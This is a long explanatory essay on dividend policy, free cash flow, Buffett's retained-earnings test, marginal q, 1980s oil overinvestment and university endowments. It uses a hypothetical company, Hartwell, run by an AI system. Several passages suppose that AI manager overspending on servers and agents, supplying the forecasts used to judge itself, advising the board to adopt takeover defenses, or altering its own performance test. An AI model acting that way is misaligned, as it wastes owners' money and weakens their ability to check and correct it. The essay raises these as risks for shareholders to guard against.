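If dividends stop waste, investors should especially welcome an increase at companies likely to waste money. In 1989, Larry Lang and Robert Litzenberger tested this by treating a Tobin's q below one as a sign of overinvestment. Share prices reacted more strongly to large dividend changes at companies with a q below one. This fits Jensen's theory better than the signaling theory, in which managers raise dividends when they expect higher earnings, so investors should welcome an increase at any company.

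David Denis, Diane Denis and Atulya Sarin replied in 1994 that q no longer mattered once they allowed for the size of the dividend change and the company's dividend yield. Analysts changed their earnings forecasts after dividend changes, as the signaling theory predicts. Companies with low q also increased their capital spending after raising dividends, whereas payouts that curbed overinvestment should have reduced it. These findings make dividend announcements weak evidence that payouts discipline managers. Gordon and Dietz (2006), in *Dividends and Taxes*, compared three theories of dividends with a wider body of evidence. None fit all of it, though they found the agency explanation the most promising.

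### Do stronger owners get more cash?

A low payout could mean that shareholders are too weak to demand their money, or that they trust the managers and see no need to. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (1998) modeled both possibilities in *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies Around the World*. In the outcome model, shareholders use their legal rights to extract dividends, so stronger rights mean higher payouts. In the substitute model, managers in countries with weak rights pay dividends to build a good reputation that will help them sell shares later, so stronger rights mean lower payouts.

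"Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World" compared 4,000 companies in 33 countries and found support for the outcome model, in which companies pay dividends because shareholders pressure them to. In countries with strong shareholder protection, fast-growing companies also paid lower dividends than slow-growing ones, which suggests that shareholders who could insist on their money were willing to wait when the prospects were good.

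In *A Cultural Explanation for the Agency Model of Dividends*, however, Fidrmuc and Jacob (2008) found that national culture explained payouts better than the origin of a country's legal system, across 6,982 companies in 41 countries. Within the United States, Jiraporn and Ning (2006) found that companies with weaker shareholder rights paid higher dividends, which supports the substitute model.

An American tax cut in May 2003 provides a cleaner test. It lowered the top tax rate on dividends from 35 to 15 percent, which made payouts more valuable to taxable shareholders without changing what companies could invest in. Chetty and Saez (2004), in *Dividend Taxes and Corporate Behavior*, found that the number of listed companies paying dividends began to rise that year after more than two decades of decline. In the published version, they estimated that dividend payments rose by 20 percent.

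Only companies with lower growth forecasts responded to the tax cut. The response was strongest where large taxable institutions or independent directors held many shares. It was also stronger where executives owned many shares and few stock options, probably because paying a dividend lowers the share price and option holders don't receive the dividend. This is the best evidence that payouts depend on who has power in a company, since the tax cut reached companies with strong and weak owners at the same time.

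Companies paid out more after the 2003 US dividend tax cut, but that doesn't show that the extra payouts reduced waste. In a 2015 paper, Danny Yagan compared companies affected by the cut with similar businesses taxed under different rules and found no detectable change in investment. The money seems to have come from cash balances or borrowing rather than canceled projects.

### Payout and a company's age

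Young companies are right not to pay dividends, because they usually have more good projects than cash. They would have to raise new money to replace whatever they paid out, with fees and sometimes at a bad price. As a company matures, its profits outgrow its opportunities, and under this life-cycle account of dividends it should then start to pay them.

DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004), in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, measured maturity by the share of a company's equity that it had earned and kept, as opposed to the share that investors had put in:

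Earned share = retained earnings ÷ total common equity

Among American industrial companies from 1973 to 2002, only 3.6 percent of those with a negative earned share paid dividends. The proportion rose with each step up in the earned share, reaching 81 percent among companies that had earned at least 90 percent of their equity. The pattern held after accounting for size, profitability, growth and cash. For a company of median size on the New York Stock Exchange, the estimated probability of paying dividends rose from about 50 percent at an earned share of 10 percent to over 80 percent at an earned share of 90 percent.

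Cash holdings were a much worse guide to which companies paid dividends, because a large balance often means that a young company has just sold shares. Dividend payers typically held less cash than non-payers.

DeAngelo and colleagues also estimated that if the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers had paid no dividends since 1950, they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash by 2002, or 51 percent of their assets, instead of $160 billion, or 6 percent. The estimate assumes that managers would have kept the money as cash and that it would have earned nothing after inflation. Jensen's theory suggests that they would have spent much of it.

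The same results are also consistent with loyal managers, who would pay out more as their investment opportunities ran short. The 2004 draft presented the results as evidence that dividends limit agency problems, and the version published in 2006 as support for the life-cycle theory. The distinction matters little to an owner, because a mature company that pays out nothing is unusual under either theory.

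Suppose Hartwell's shareholders have put in $40 million over the years and the company has kept $360 million of profit. Its earned share is 90 percent, which puts it in the group where 81 percent of companies paid dividends. Hartwell pays one too, but only $5 million. The study recorded only whether companies paid, so a small dividend counts as much as a large one. Buybacks also make the earned share look larger, because they reduce total equity but not retained earnings.

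### Payouts since the 1980s

American companies now pay out far more than when Jensen wrote. Kahle and Stulz (2020), in *Why Are Corporate Payouts So High in the 2000s*, found that average yearly payouts by listed industrial companies, after inflation, were more than three times as large from 2000 to 2019 as from 1971 to 1999. Higher income accounts for 37 percent of the increase, and a higher payout rate for the other 63 percent. Companies had more free cash flow and paid out a larger part of it. A review by DeAngelo, Kahle and Skinner (2025), *Agency cost of free cash flow, capital allocation, and payouts*, adds that companies in the distribution phase dominate the stock market by value and earnings, and that buybacks have recently become a political issue.

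Critics think that payouts have gone too far. *Disgorge the Cash* (2016) argues that companies once borrowed to invest and now borrow to enrich shareholders, so new money no longer leads to new equipment. But Kahle and Stulz found that capital spending fell by similar amounts at companies with high payouts and at others. If payouts were the cause, it should have fallen more at the high-payout companies. The critics can still point to research spending. According to the Cato Institute's *Corporate Reinvestment*, a summary of the study, companies that paid nothing moved the money into research, while those that paid out raised research spending by less than they had cut capital spending.

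Buybacks seem to displace useful spending when managers are chasing an earnings target. Hartwell has 50 million shares priced at $20, so a profit of $100 million is $2.00 a share. If analysts expect $2.02, the company can reach that by spending $10 million to buy back half a million shares, because 100 ÷ 49.5 = 2.02. Heitor Almeida, Vyacheslav Fos and Mathias Kronlund showed in 2016 that buybacks were much more common at companies that would otherwise have just missed the forecast than at those that would have just met it. Companies on either side of that line should be nearly identical, yet those that bought back shares to meet the forecast went on to cut investment and jobs. This is good evidence of harm, but only from buybacks made to meet a forecast. In the survey *Payout Policy in the 21st Century*, executives said that they use buybacks to affect earnings per share. They gave at most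 moderate support to agency theories, which is unsurprising because those theories say that payouts restrain executives.

A target for earnings per share can also produce a low payout. *max EPS Payout Policy* shows that a manager who cares only about this figure keeps cash whenever a project returns more than the company's earnings yield (earnings per share divided by share price). Hartwell's earnings yield is 10 percent, so such a manager would have rejected servers and agents that return 4 percent. Spending the $55 million on buybacks would lift next year's earnings per share to about $2.12, against $2.04 from the purchase. At a share price of $70, the yield would be under 3 percent, and the same manager would buy the servers because of a bad target rather than a wish to build an empire.

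### When a low payout is informative

A low payout means little when a company is young, short of cash or regularly selling new shares. It means more when most of the company's equity is retained profit, its debts are small, and its profits exceed what its good projects need year after year. A weak board or scattered shareholders add to the concern, since the 2003 tax cut had the most effect where owners were strong. Even then, Schneider finds that ordinary investment frictions, such as the cost of expanding quickly, account for much of the payouts companies choose.

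Hartwell fits most of the worrying description. It paid out 5 percent of its profit and about 8 percent of its free cash flow, and it needed no outside money. Its shareholders could learn more by asking for the remaining $55 million of free cash flow before the AI system spends it. A loyal manager could either send the money or list projects expected to earn more than 10 percent. If the system does neither, that is a stronger reason for suspicion than the small dividend.

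## Does each retained dollar create a dollar of value for the owners?

A low payout shows that a company has kept most of its profit, but not whether its owners would have done better with the cash. Warren Buffett, who ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway for six decades until the end of 2025, judged this by whether each dollar of profit a company kept added at least a dollar to its market value over several years.

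### Buffett's rule

In *Warren Buffett's 1982 Shareholder Letter*, Buffett wrote that Berkshire aimed to invest in companies that would create a dollar of value for their owners with each dollar they retained. At some companies, retained earnings had added almost nothing to market value or had reduced it, while at others each retained dollar had added two dollars or more.

Two years later he gave his reasons, in a passage reprinted in *Warren Buffett* (The Acquirer's Multiple, 2024). Managers like to keep earnings, he wrote, partly "to expand the corporate empire over which the managers rule". He thought a business should keep money it could safely pay out only if there was a reasonable prospect that each dollar kept would create at least a dollar of market value. To do that, the money must earn at least the cost of capital. If that cost is 10 percent, a dollar that earns 7 cents a year forever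 is worth only 70 cents.

Buffett's bad example was the New York utility Consolidated Edison in the 1970s (The Acquirer's Multiple, *Warren Buffett*, 2021). Harsh regulation had helped push its shares down to a quarter of book value, so each dollar it retained became 25 cents of market value, yet it still reinvested most of its earnings.

The same calculation applies to the years when Hartwell was smaller. It earned $22 million a year and paid out $2 million of that, so over five years it kept $100 million. If its market value rose from $200 million to $270 million over that time, each retained dollar added 70 cents of value. Ignoring tax, the shareholders would have been $30 million better off with the cash.

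### How the test can mislead

The calculation attributes the whole change in the share price to the retained money. Suppose that during those five years investors came to pay 30 percent more for a dollar of earnings at every company. Hartwell would then be worth 270 × 1.30 = $351 million at the end of the five years. Its value would have risen by $1.51 for each retained dollar, even though the AI system had invested no better. Subtracting the rise in a share index would overcorrect, because part of that rise comes from profits that other companies kept and invested.

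A slow payoff has the opposite effect. Suppose the general level of prices didn't change, but $40 million of the $100 million went into planning software that earns nothing during the five years and brings in $72.6 million two years later. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that income is worth 72.6 ÷ 1.10² = $60 million at the end of the five years. If investors ignore the software until customers pay for it, they see a gain of $70 million when the true gain is $130 million, or $1.30 for each dollar retained.

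An inflated starting price also makes good investment look bad. If enthusiastic investors valued Hartwell at $200 million when it was worth $150 million, and the final price is accurate, the true gain is $120 million, or $1.20 for each retained dollar.

The test can mislead even when the starting price is accurate. Suppose investors knew from the start that the AI system would turn the next $100 million into $70 million of value. They would have taken the $30 million loss off the price, so Hartwell would have started at about $170 million and risen to $270 million. Each retained dollar would then appear to have created exactly one dollar of value, so a company that everyone already regards as an empire-builder can pass.

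### How Buffett changed the test

Buffett (1996), in *An Owner's Manual*, promised shareholders that he would apply the one-dollar test to Berkshire over rolling five-year periods. If Berkshire could no longer create extra value by keeping its earnings, it would pay them out.

He rewrote the test after a shareholder asked about it at the 2009 annual meeting, as The Rational Walk's *An Examination of Berkshire Hathaway's Retained Earnings Test* (2014) recounts. Buffett explained that when the stock market falls sharply, investors may pay less for each dollar of Berkshire's book value, and the company then fails however well it has invested. It had fallen far short in 1971–75, before he wrote the rule. The new version has two conditions:

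- Berkshire's book value must grow faster over five years than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.
- Its shares must consistently sell for more than book value.

The revision handles falling markets, but it is a much weaker check on new spending. Suppose Hartwell's book value was $100 million at the start of the five years. Keeping $100 million of profit doubles it, so Hartwell meets the first condition unless the index also doubles. Its market value of $270 million exceeds its new book value of $200 million, so it meets the second. Hartwell passes even though each retained dollar added only 70 cents of value, because its premium over book value comes from the profitable business it already had.

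In January 2014, The Rational Walk calculated that Berkshire itself was almost certain to fail the new test for the first time, over 2009–2013. Fortune reported a year later that the index had beaten Berkshire's growth in book value in four of the previous five years. Berkshire added its market value, which had grown far more than book value over 50 years, to the performance table in its annual report, although Buffett had criticized people who shoot an arrow into a blank canvas and then draw the bullseye around it.

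But there was a good reason to look beyond book value. Berkshire bought the railroad BNSF in 2010, and over the next four years the shares of BNSF's closest listed rival rose by more than 170 percent. If BNSF's value rose similarly, Berkshire's book value did not include the increase.

Berkshire's dividend policy now depends on a forecast. *Berkshire Hathaway's Abel Vows Firm Will Thrive Beyond Buffett* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Buffett's successor, Greg Abel, said the company will pay no dividend as long as each retained dollar is "reasonably likely" to create more than a dollar of market value. Berkshire held $373.3 billion in cash at the time. A poor five-year record doesn't by itself contradict such a forecast. Hartwell's shareholders would do better to choose the test period and the adjustment for market movements in advance, and to keep the AI system from changing either.

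### Studies of retained earnings

Economists studied this question before Buffett wrote his rule. In 1970, William Baumol, Peggy Heim, Burton Malkiel and Richard Quandt compared how much large American companies had invested with how much their profits later rose. They estimated that reinvested cash flow earned only 3.0 to 4.6 percent a year, significantly less than money from new debt or new shares. Shareholders could have earned 13 to 18 percent in the stock market over the same period.

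Irwin Friend and Frank Husic replied in 1973 that the result depended heavily on the statistical method. Later papers supported each side, and the debate ended without a clear winner. In *Rates of return on corporate investment* (1993), Mueller and Elizabeth Reardon identified two weaknesses in the original approach. Accounting profit is a poor measure of economic profit, and the researcher has to choose how long to wait for an investment to pay off. If Hartwell invests $20 million and its profit is $1 million higher after two years but $3 million higher after five, the return is 5 percent or 15 percent depending on that choice.

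### Marginal q

Mueller and Reardon used the change in market value instead, since a share price should already reflect all the profits that investors expect. The resulting ratio is marginal q:

Marginal q = (change in market value + depreciation) ÷ investment

Market value here means the company's shares plus its debt, and depreciation is the value that its existing assets lost over the period. Investment covers everything the company could have paid out but kept, together with any new money it raised:

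Investment = after-tax profit + accounting depreciation − dividends + new debt + new shares + research + advertising

A marginal q of 0.7 means that investment earned 70 percent of the cost of capital. Unlike Tobin's q, it measures only new investment, so poor returns on new projects aren't averaged with the returns on successful older ones.

Marginal q depends heavily on the assumed depreciation rate. If Hartwell had no debt and spent nothing on research or advertising, it invested 22 + 8 − 2 = $28 million a year, or $140 million over the five years. Suppose its market value rose evenly and its assets lost 4 percent of that value each year, about $46 million in total. Marginal q is then (70 + 46) ÷ 140 = 0.83. At 10 percent a year, the rate Mueller and Reardon assumed for individual companies, the loss is $114 million and marginal q is 1.31. The one-dollar test doesn't require choosing a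 rate, but it relies on the depreciation in the company's accounts.

Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu (2003), in *Corporate Governance and the Returns on Investment*, estimated depreciation separately for each industry, using data on about 19,000 companies in 61 countries from 1985 to 2000. They measured each company against its country's average for the year to remove general swings in share prices. Marginal q was 1.05 in the United States, 0.86 in Japan, 0.85 in Britain, 0.57 in both Germany and France, 0.45 in China and 0.25 in Brazil.

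The next table groups countries by the origin of their legal systems. The first column comes from a slightly larger sample than the others, which split investment by where the money came from:

| Legal origin | All investment | Retained cash flow | New debt | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.02 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| Scandinavian | 0.78 | 1.31 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| German | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
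| French | 0.59 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 0.52 |

In the English and German groups, retained cash earned the least, as Jensen would have expected. New debt earned roughly its cost everywhere, probably because lenders can enforce their contracts. The Scandinavian companies, whose retained cash did best, don't fit Jensen's theory. The figures for retained cash may be too high, since good business raises both profits and share prices.

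The pattern was clearer among companies whose total investment earned less than its cost. These made up 45 percent of the English group, and their retained cash had a marginal q of 0.36, compared with 0.77 for new debt. Gugler and colleagues chose these companies using the same data, so some were probably just unlucky.

Companies with entrenched managers also created less value from their investments. In the United States, predicted marginal q rose from 0.95 at companies whose managers owned no shares to 1.21 where they owned 22 percent, then fell to 0.92 at 68 percent. Owning some shares gives managers a reason to care about the share price, but a large stake makes them hard to dismiss.

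All of these estimates assume that investors are right on average. Gugler and colleagues argue that investors could not underestimate French companies year after year without noticing. That is reasonable over long periods, but the fastest-growing American companies disappointed their shareholders for up to five years, so prices can take a long time to correct. For independent Japanese companies, marginal q was 1.07 in 1985–1995 and 0.59 in 1996–2000, after the Asian financial crisis, and their managers are unlikely to have become so much worse so quickly. Gugler and colleagues also accept that marginal q is too low when investors foresee good projects and too high when they foresee bad ones, though they cite earlier work that found no systematic bias.

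### What the test adds, and what it needs

Even with these faults, comparing value created with money kept is a better guide than the amount of investment. Two companies that each keep $100 million look the same in a study of spending, even if one gains $150 million in market value and the other $70 million. The comparison also allows for poor opportunities, because a loyal manager in a declining industry invests little, and that investment still earns its cost of capital. State-controlled companies in Austria, Germany and Switzerland had a marginal q of 0.37, and Gugler and colleagues argue that weak industries can't excuse this, since the managers could have invested less.

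Both the one-dollar test and marginal q average over everything a company invests, so gains on good projects can still offset losses on bad ones. Of Hartwell's latest $95 million, $55 million went to servers and agents worth $52 million. If the other $40 million went into projects worth $48 million, the total is worth $100 million, or $1.05 for each dollar. Hartwell passes despite the $3 million loss on servers and agents.

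The test also needs a price that the manager doesn't control. The three small digital businesses that a network of AI agents now runs have no share price, so their owner would need an appraisal. If the AI agents supplied the forecasts behind the appraisal, they would be helping to judge their own performance.

For a single listed company, random movement in the share price is the biggest problem. Share prices around the world have typically moved by about 48 percent a year for reasons unrelated to the overall market. If each year's movement is independent, the typical movement over five years is about 107 percent, or $214 million for a company that starts at $200 million. Hartwell fell short by $30 million, so its 70 cents of value per retained dollar could easily be luck.

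Waiting longer improves reliability only slowly, and it is expensive. Hartwell now keeps $95 million a year, so shareholders would leave $475 million with the AI system before they had a new five-year result. Checking every year would be faster but much less reliable. If each retained dollar produced 70 cents of value, the yearly shortfall would be $28.5 million, but the company's market value could easily rise or fall by $480 million in the same year for other reasons.

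## How did the oil industry overinvest in the 1980s, and what stopped it?

Jensen's main example is the American oil industry of the early 1980s. It was a better test of managers than one company's share price because dozens of companies were spending heavily on exploration and outsiders could measure how much oil they found.

### More cash and fewer good wells

Gately (1986) reports in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* that the inflation-adjusted price of crude oil more than tripled in 1973–74 and doubled again in 1979–80. Consumers slowly learned to use less, and world demand fell by about 10 percent between 1979 and 1983. The price dropped by nearly 40 percent from 1981 to 1985, and by more than half in the first half of 1986.

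The high prices made oil companies rich, because their old fields cost little more to pump than before. In 1984 the ten largest had a cash flow of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the top 200 companies in a business magazine's survey. But new wells were less attractive. Jensen points out in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers* that exploration had become more expensive, interest rates had risen faster than inflation, and newly found oil was harder to sell because consumption had fallen.

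Suppose a company spends $12 to find a barrel that will earn $25 in ten years, after pumping costs. At a cost of capital of 5 percent, that barrel is worth about $15 today, so the company should drill. At 10 percent it is worth $9.64, and the company loses about 20 cents of every dollar it spends. Meanwhile, its old fields may be earning more than ever. Jensen concluded that the industry needed to shrink while its profits were high.

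The industry kept exploring instead, partly because politicians and the public thought reserves were too low and wanted the profits reinvested. Companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the retailer Marcor, Exxon acquired the office equipment maker Vydec, and Sohio, ARCO and Amoco all bought mining companies. Jensen counted these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, though he partly blamed bad luck in the minerals industry. He also thought they harmed the economy less than drilling would have, since the money went to the sellers' shareholders.

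### What a dollar of exploration found

Bernard Picchi, of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, compared what 30 large oil companies spent on exploration and development in 1982–84 with the present value of the oil and gas they added. As Jensen reports, each dollar spent produced between less than 60 cents and slightly more than 90 cents of value, depending on the year and the method. These figures are averages, so the worst wells returned even less. Much of the spending earned too little even at $30 a barrel, above the $26 or $27 that oil then sold for, so returns were low even without the price collapse of 1986. Picchi advised 23 of the companies to cut their exploration and production spending immediately, by perhaps 25 to 30 percent.

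Investors seem to have had doubts about exploration spending earlier. McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, studied 658 announcements of capital budgets from 1975 to 1981. Shares of industrial companies generally rose when a company announced a larger budget and fell when it announced a smaller one. But shares fell by an average of 0.55 percent when companies raised their exploration budgets, and rose by 1.49 percent when they cut them.

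Jensen cited both results as evidence of waste, but only the fall was statistically significant. McConnell and Muscarella were cautious about this odd pattern, which appeared only after they sorted the budgets by purpose. They suggested that taxes on excess profits and restrictions on dividends might have pushed companies to overinvest. They also reported two explanations from colleagues that don't involve overinvestment. Investors could have taken a larger budget as a sign that drilling was costing more than expected, or that existing reserves were smaller than they had thought.

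Griffin (1988), in *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis*, studied what drove the spending at 25 petroleum companies from 1979 to 1985. Exploration spending mostly followed expected profitability, but companies with more cash spent more even after he controlled for that. The effect was too small to fully explain the gains shareholders made when companies later restructured. Baltagi and Griffin (1989), in *Alternative Models of Managerial Behavior*, tested whether the inefficiency came from differences between individual managers or from free cash flow, and found considerable support for free cash flow.

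### Buying oil instead of drilling for it

In the early 1980s a company could get oil more cheaply by buying another oil company's shares than by exploring. Jensen argued that share prices were low because investors valued the oil correctly and then subtracted the money they expected managers to waste.

Suppose an oil company has reserves worth $10 billion, and investors expect it to spend $1 billion a year forever on exploration that returns 70 cents on the dollar. At a 10 percent cost of capital, the losses of $300 million a year are worth $3 billion today, so the company's shares are worth $7 billion in total. A bidder could pay 30 percent more than that, $9.1 billion, stop the exploration, and own $10 billion of oil. If the bidder spent the same $9.1 billion on exploration instead, it would find oil worth about $6.4 billion.

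T. Boone Pickens, who ran the much smaller Mesa Petroleum, saw this opportunity early. His group bought a large stake in Gulf Oil in 1983, and Gulf sold itself to Chevron the following year. Jensen estimated that shareholders gained more than $17 billion in total from three mergers: Gulf with Chevron, Getty with Texaco, and Conoco with DuPont.

Some companies changed course without being taken over. Phillips and Unocal did so after Mesa bid for them, while ARCO acted voluntarily. Jensen contrasted them with Diamond Shamrock, whose reorganization increased exploration:

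| Company | Cash returned to shareholders | Spending | Change in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips | Bought back 53% of its shares with $4.5 billion of debt; raised its dividend 25% | Cut capital spending | +20% |
| Unocal | Bought back 52% of its shares with $4.2 billion of debt | Planned cuts in capital spending | +35% |
| ARCO | Bought back 25% of its shares for $4 billion; raised its dividend 33% | Cut exploration and development 35–40% | +30% |
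| Diamond Shamrock | Bought back 6% of its shares for $200 million; cut its dividend 43% | Raised exploration by $100 million a year | −2% |

The pattern fits Jensen's theory, but four companies are a small sample, and tax savings on interest could explain much of the gain. Companies paid 46 percent tax on their profits, so if Phillips had kept its $4.5 billion of new debt forever, the savings would have been worth up to $2.1 billion, more than the $1.2 billion rise in its market value. But Phillips planned to sell $2 billion of assets, so it probably meant to repay some of the debt soon, which would have made the savings smaller. ARCO's cut to its exploration budget is better evidence of a change in behavior, because it came before oil prices collapsed in 1986. After the collapse, any sensible company would have drilled less, even without a takeover threat.

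### Had the companies simply forecast high prices?

The companies may have made an honest mistake that nearly everyone shared. In 1980–81 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University compared ten leading models of the world oil market under twelve sets of assumptions. Gately reports that no model put the price in 2000 below its 1980 level under any of the assumptions. For a typical set of assumptions, the forecasts for 2000 ranged from $40 to $80 a barrel in 1981 dollars. Only three models predicted that the price would fall by 1985, and they predicted less than half the actual fall.

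Forecasts like these could justify a lot of drilling. If managers expected the barrel in the earlier example to earn $35 in ten years instead of $25, it was worth about $13.50 to them at a 10 percent cost of capital, so spending $12 to find it made sense. Experts kept overestimating prices even after the collapse. Gately's own simulations projected a price of $55 to $60 by 2000, in 1985 dollars, roughly three times the actual price.

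High oil price forecasts explain the drilling in 1980 much better than the drilling in 1984. An annual poll of energy analysts began in 1981, and by 1986 its median forecast for 2000 had fallen as steeply as the actual price. Loyal managers who believed such forecasts should have cut their budgets as the forecasts fell. High price forecasts were also no reason to buy a department store chain or a maker of office equipment. Most likely, optimism about prices started the boom, and plentiful cash let companies continue it after the reasons for it had weakened.

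### Companies whose cash changed

The 1986 collapse in oil prices left oil companies with less cash but did not make their shops or chemical plants worse investments. This makes it easier to separate the effect of cash on investment from the effect of forecasts. *Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) found that oil companies cut investment in their non-oil subsidiaries significantly compared with other firms in those industries. The cuts were concentrated in subsidiaries that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985. This suggests that oil money had been paying for projects that managers gave up once there was less of it.

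Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, disputed the idea that these companies were short of money. Cash flow had risen at six of the 26 companies in Lamont's sample, and seven others had cut their total investment by more than their cash flow fell. The 26 together ended the year with $31.5 billion in cash and securities, over 25 percent more than a year earlier, and more than half of them bought back shares. Jensen's theory does not require a shortage, since managers may give up wasteful projects once they have less to spend. But Schnure's figures make it hard to say that falling cash flow caused the cuts. After the bids for Gulf, Phillips and Unocal, managers may also have cut investment to avoid a takeover.

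When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the oil price rose sharply for a few months. This gave producers extra cash without improving their long-term opportunities, which makes it easier to see how the cash itself affected their spending. Harford and Haushalter (1998), in *The Allocation of Free Cash Flow*, found that most of them used the money to expand. Companies whose managers owned more of the shares spent less on expansion, as one would expect if expansion benefited managers more than shareholders. The results also gave some support to the view that companies expanded because they had previously been short of money, and neither explanation dominated.

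The most detailed evidence comes from the auctions in which the US government sells the right to explore tracts of federal land. The records show what each winner paid and whether the tract later produced oil or gas. *Profitable Investments or Dissipated Cash?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2005) compared companies in the same year, so a forecast they all shared could not explain the differences. When a company had unusually high cash flow, it spent more on leases by paying more for each tract, not by getting more tracts or acres. The paper found these higher payments even after controlling for features that might predict a tract's return, and the extra spending did not produce more successful tracts.

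Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers were using the cash for a "quiet life" instead of building empires. A manager with plenty of money can bid high to avoid working out exactly what a tract is worth. Hartwell's AI system could waste money in the same way by accepting a server supplier's first price. Shareholders who looked only for new subsidiaries and extra agents would miss this, because the company would be no bigger than it should be.

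### Shale drilling in the 2010s

The American industry overspent again in the 2010s, this time on extracting oil from shale, a dense rock, which new drilling methods had made practical. Year after year, many producers spent more than their operations brought in and covered the difference by borrowing and selling shares. Shareholders often earned poor returns, and many producers went bankrupt after oil prices fell in 2014 and again in 2020.

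Jensen's theory does not fit this boom well, because the companies had little free cash flow and had to keep asking investors for money. That restrains managers only if the investors are skeptical, and for several years lenders and shareholders were as hopeful about shale as the managers were. Late in the decade, shareholders began to insist on "capital discipline", which meant that producers should spend less than they earned and pay out the rest. When the oil price recovered in 2021 and 2022, many large listed producers held back on drilling and raised their dividends and buybacks, unlike their predecessors after the price rises of the 1970s.

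Managers also seem to have paid more attention to the market during the shale boom. *Investment Opportunities, Market Feedback, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2026) compares oil and gas companies with similar companies in other capital-intensive industries. During the boom, the oil and gas companies published more forecasts of their capital spending, and their actual spending followed the share price reaction to those forecasts more closely than before. The paper interprets this as managers learning from informed investors. That can improve decisions, but investors who were too optimistic about shale would have encouraged managers to overspend.

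### Why outsiders could see the waste and stop it

Picchi could judge exploration from outside, without knowing what managers had expected, because oil companies publish the oil and gas they add to their reserves and anyone can look up the price of a barrel. The same calculation for Hartwell's servers and agents gives 52 ÷ 55, or about 95 cents of value for each dollar spent, which is better than Picchi's figures for the oil industry. But the $52 million depends on what the extra capacity will earn inside Hartwell, and shareholders can't check that figure because they have neither a count of the capacity's output nor a market price for it.

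Outsiders could also act on what they knew by buying enough shares to replace the managers. This works only when the waste is large. If Hartwell lost $3 million a year forever, the losses would have a present value of $30 million at a 10 percent cost of capital, or 3 percent of its $1 billion market value. A bidder who planned only to stop the waste could therefore offer shareholders a premium of at most 3 percent, while premiums in hostile bids had historically averaged more than 30 percent. Hartwell's waste would have to grow about tenfold to attract such a bidder.

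Even in the oil industry, takeovers were a slow check on overinvestment and easy to weaken. About ten years passed between the first jump in prices and the contest for Gulf. Jensen notes that by August 1987, twelve states had passed laws that made takeovers harder, after heavy pressure from business leaders and others. Hartwell's shareholders could lose the same protection without any new law if they let its board adopt strong takeover defenses on the AI system's advice.

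## What happens to surplus in organizations without private owners?

A university has no shareholders to demand its spare cash, and no bidder can buy it and replace its managers, as Mesa tried to do with oil companies. A government-owned company is nearly as safe from takeover, because governments rarely sell. Some proposed legal forms for AI-owned firms would also leave them without private owners. If takeovers and payouts are what keep managers from wasting a surplus, organizations without either should waste a lot.

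Suppose Hartwell were a charity that planned deliveries for food banks, with the same $100 million surplus and the same $40 million of good projects. It could no longer pay its $5 million dividend, because American nonprofits may make a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control them. Returning gifts to donors is impractical and can cause the donors tax problems. *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (Core, Guay and Verdi, 2006) says managers can instead keep the money, buy buildings and equipment, provide more charity, or spend it on their own pay and perks.

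### Why universities save

Many universities save their surplus in endowments, which are investment funds that support future work. In 1988, Harvard's endowment was worth $4.2 billion and Yale's $2.1 billion. In *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, Hansmann (1990) asked why universities hold such funds. Businesses usually borrow to pay for their buildings, but these universities owned theirs outright and had billions more in stocks and bonds. Donors had restricted some of the money, but universities were free to spend about a third of the average endowment. Saving left them less to spend on that year's teaching and research.

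The usual defense of saving endowment money was fairness between generations. The economist James Tobin wrote in 1974 that trustees guard the future against the claims of the present, so they should spend only what the fund can sustain forever. Hansmann objected that future students will probably be richer than today's, so saving for them takes from the poorer to give to the richer. Endowments had earned about 4 percent a year after inflation, while income per person had grown about 2 percent. At those rates, a dollar would grow to about $7.11 over 50 years, and students would become about 2.7 times as rich. Saving could still do more good if those richer students valued an extra dollar at least a seventh as much as today's students do. But research and teaching also produce benefits decades later, so a university should buy shares only if they return more than its own work.

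Insurance is a better reason for a university to hold an endowment. A university can't sell shares in itself, its laboratories make poor collateral, and it can't easily dismiss tenured professors. In 1986 Yale's endowment was 4.4 times its annual budget. Hansmann estimated that it could have replaced all federal support, a quarter of the budget, for twenty years. Yet in the 1970s, when energy costs jumped and government support stopped growing, Yale's net withdrawals averaged only 2.2 percent of the endowment a year. Hansmann did not treat this as proof against the insurance explanation, because share prices were low and it was a bad time to sell. He also noted that most universities spent a fixed percentage of the endowment's value each year. Under that rule the budget absorbs the endowment's losses, although an endowment held as insurance should protect the budget.

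A large fund can also protect a university from outsiders. Harvard received 55 percent of its income from the Massachusetts legislature in the eighteenth century and lost that support early in the nineteenth, partly over religion. The endowment that replaced it freed Harvard from the legislature but put it under the influence of Boston's business elite. This argument for a large fund has looked stronger since April 2025, when the US government froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's research funding. Harvard responded partly by borrowing and by committing $250 million of its own money to research, about half a percent of its endowment.

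Managers may simply like large endowments. Hansmann pointed out that a reserve makes jobs safer, and that trustees, who often come from business, can judge a fund's growth far more easily than the quality of teaching. He doubted that job security explained much, since endowments were larger than needed to protect the current faculty until they retired. *Paying Managers of Complex Portfolios* finds that chief investment officers of larger endowments earn significantly more, especially in bonuses, which gives them a more direct motive, though a larger fund may also need a better manager. *Why University Endowments are Large and Risky* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) summarizes a rival account, in which endowment size depends on universities' aims, the projects available to them and the law on payouts.

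Hansmann concluded that nobody could say whether endowments were too large or too small, and that universities had given the question surprisingly little thought. He also thought the waste was limited, because money invested in stocks and bonds still finances activity elsewhere in the economy. By contrast, Hartwell's new servers and agents were worth less than they cost.

### Measuring an excess endowment

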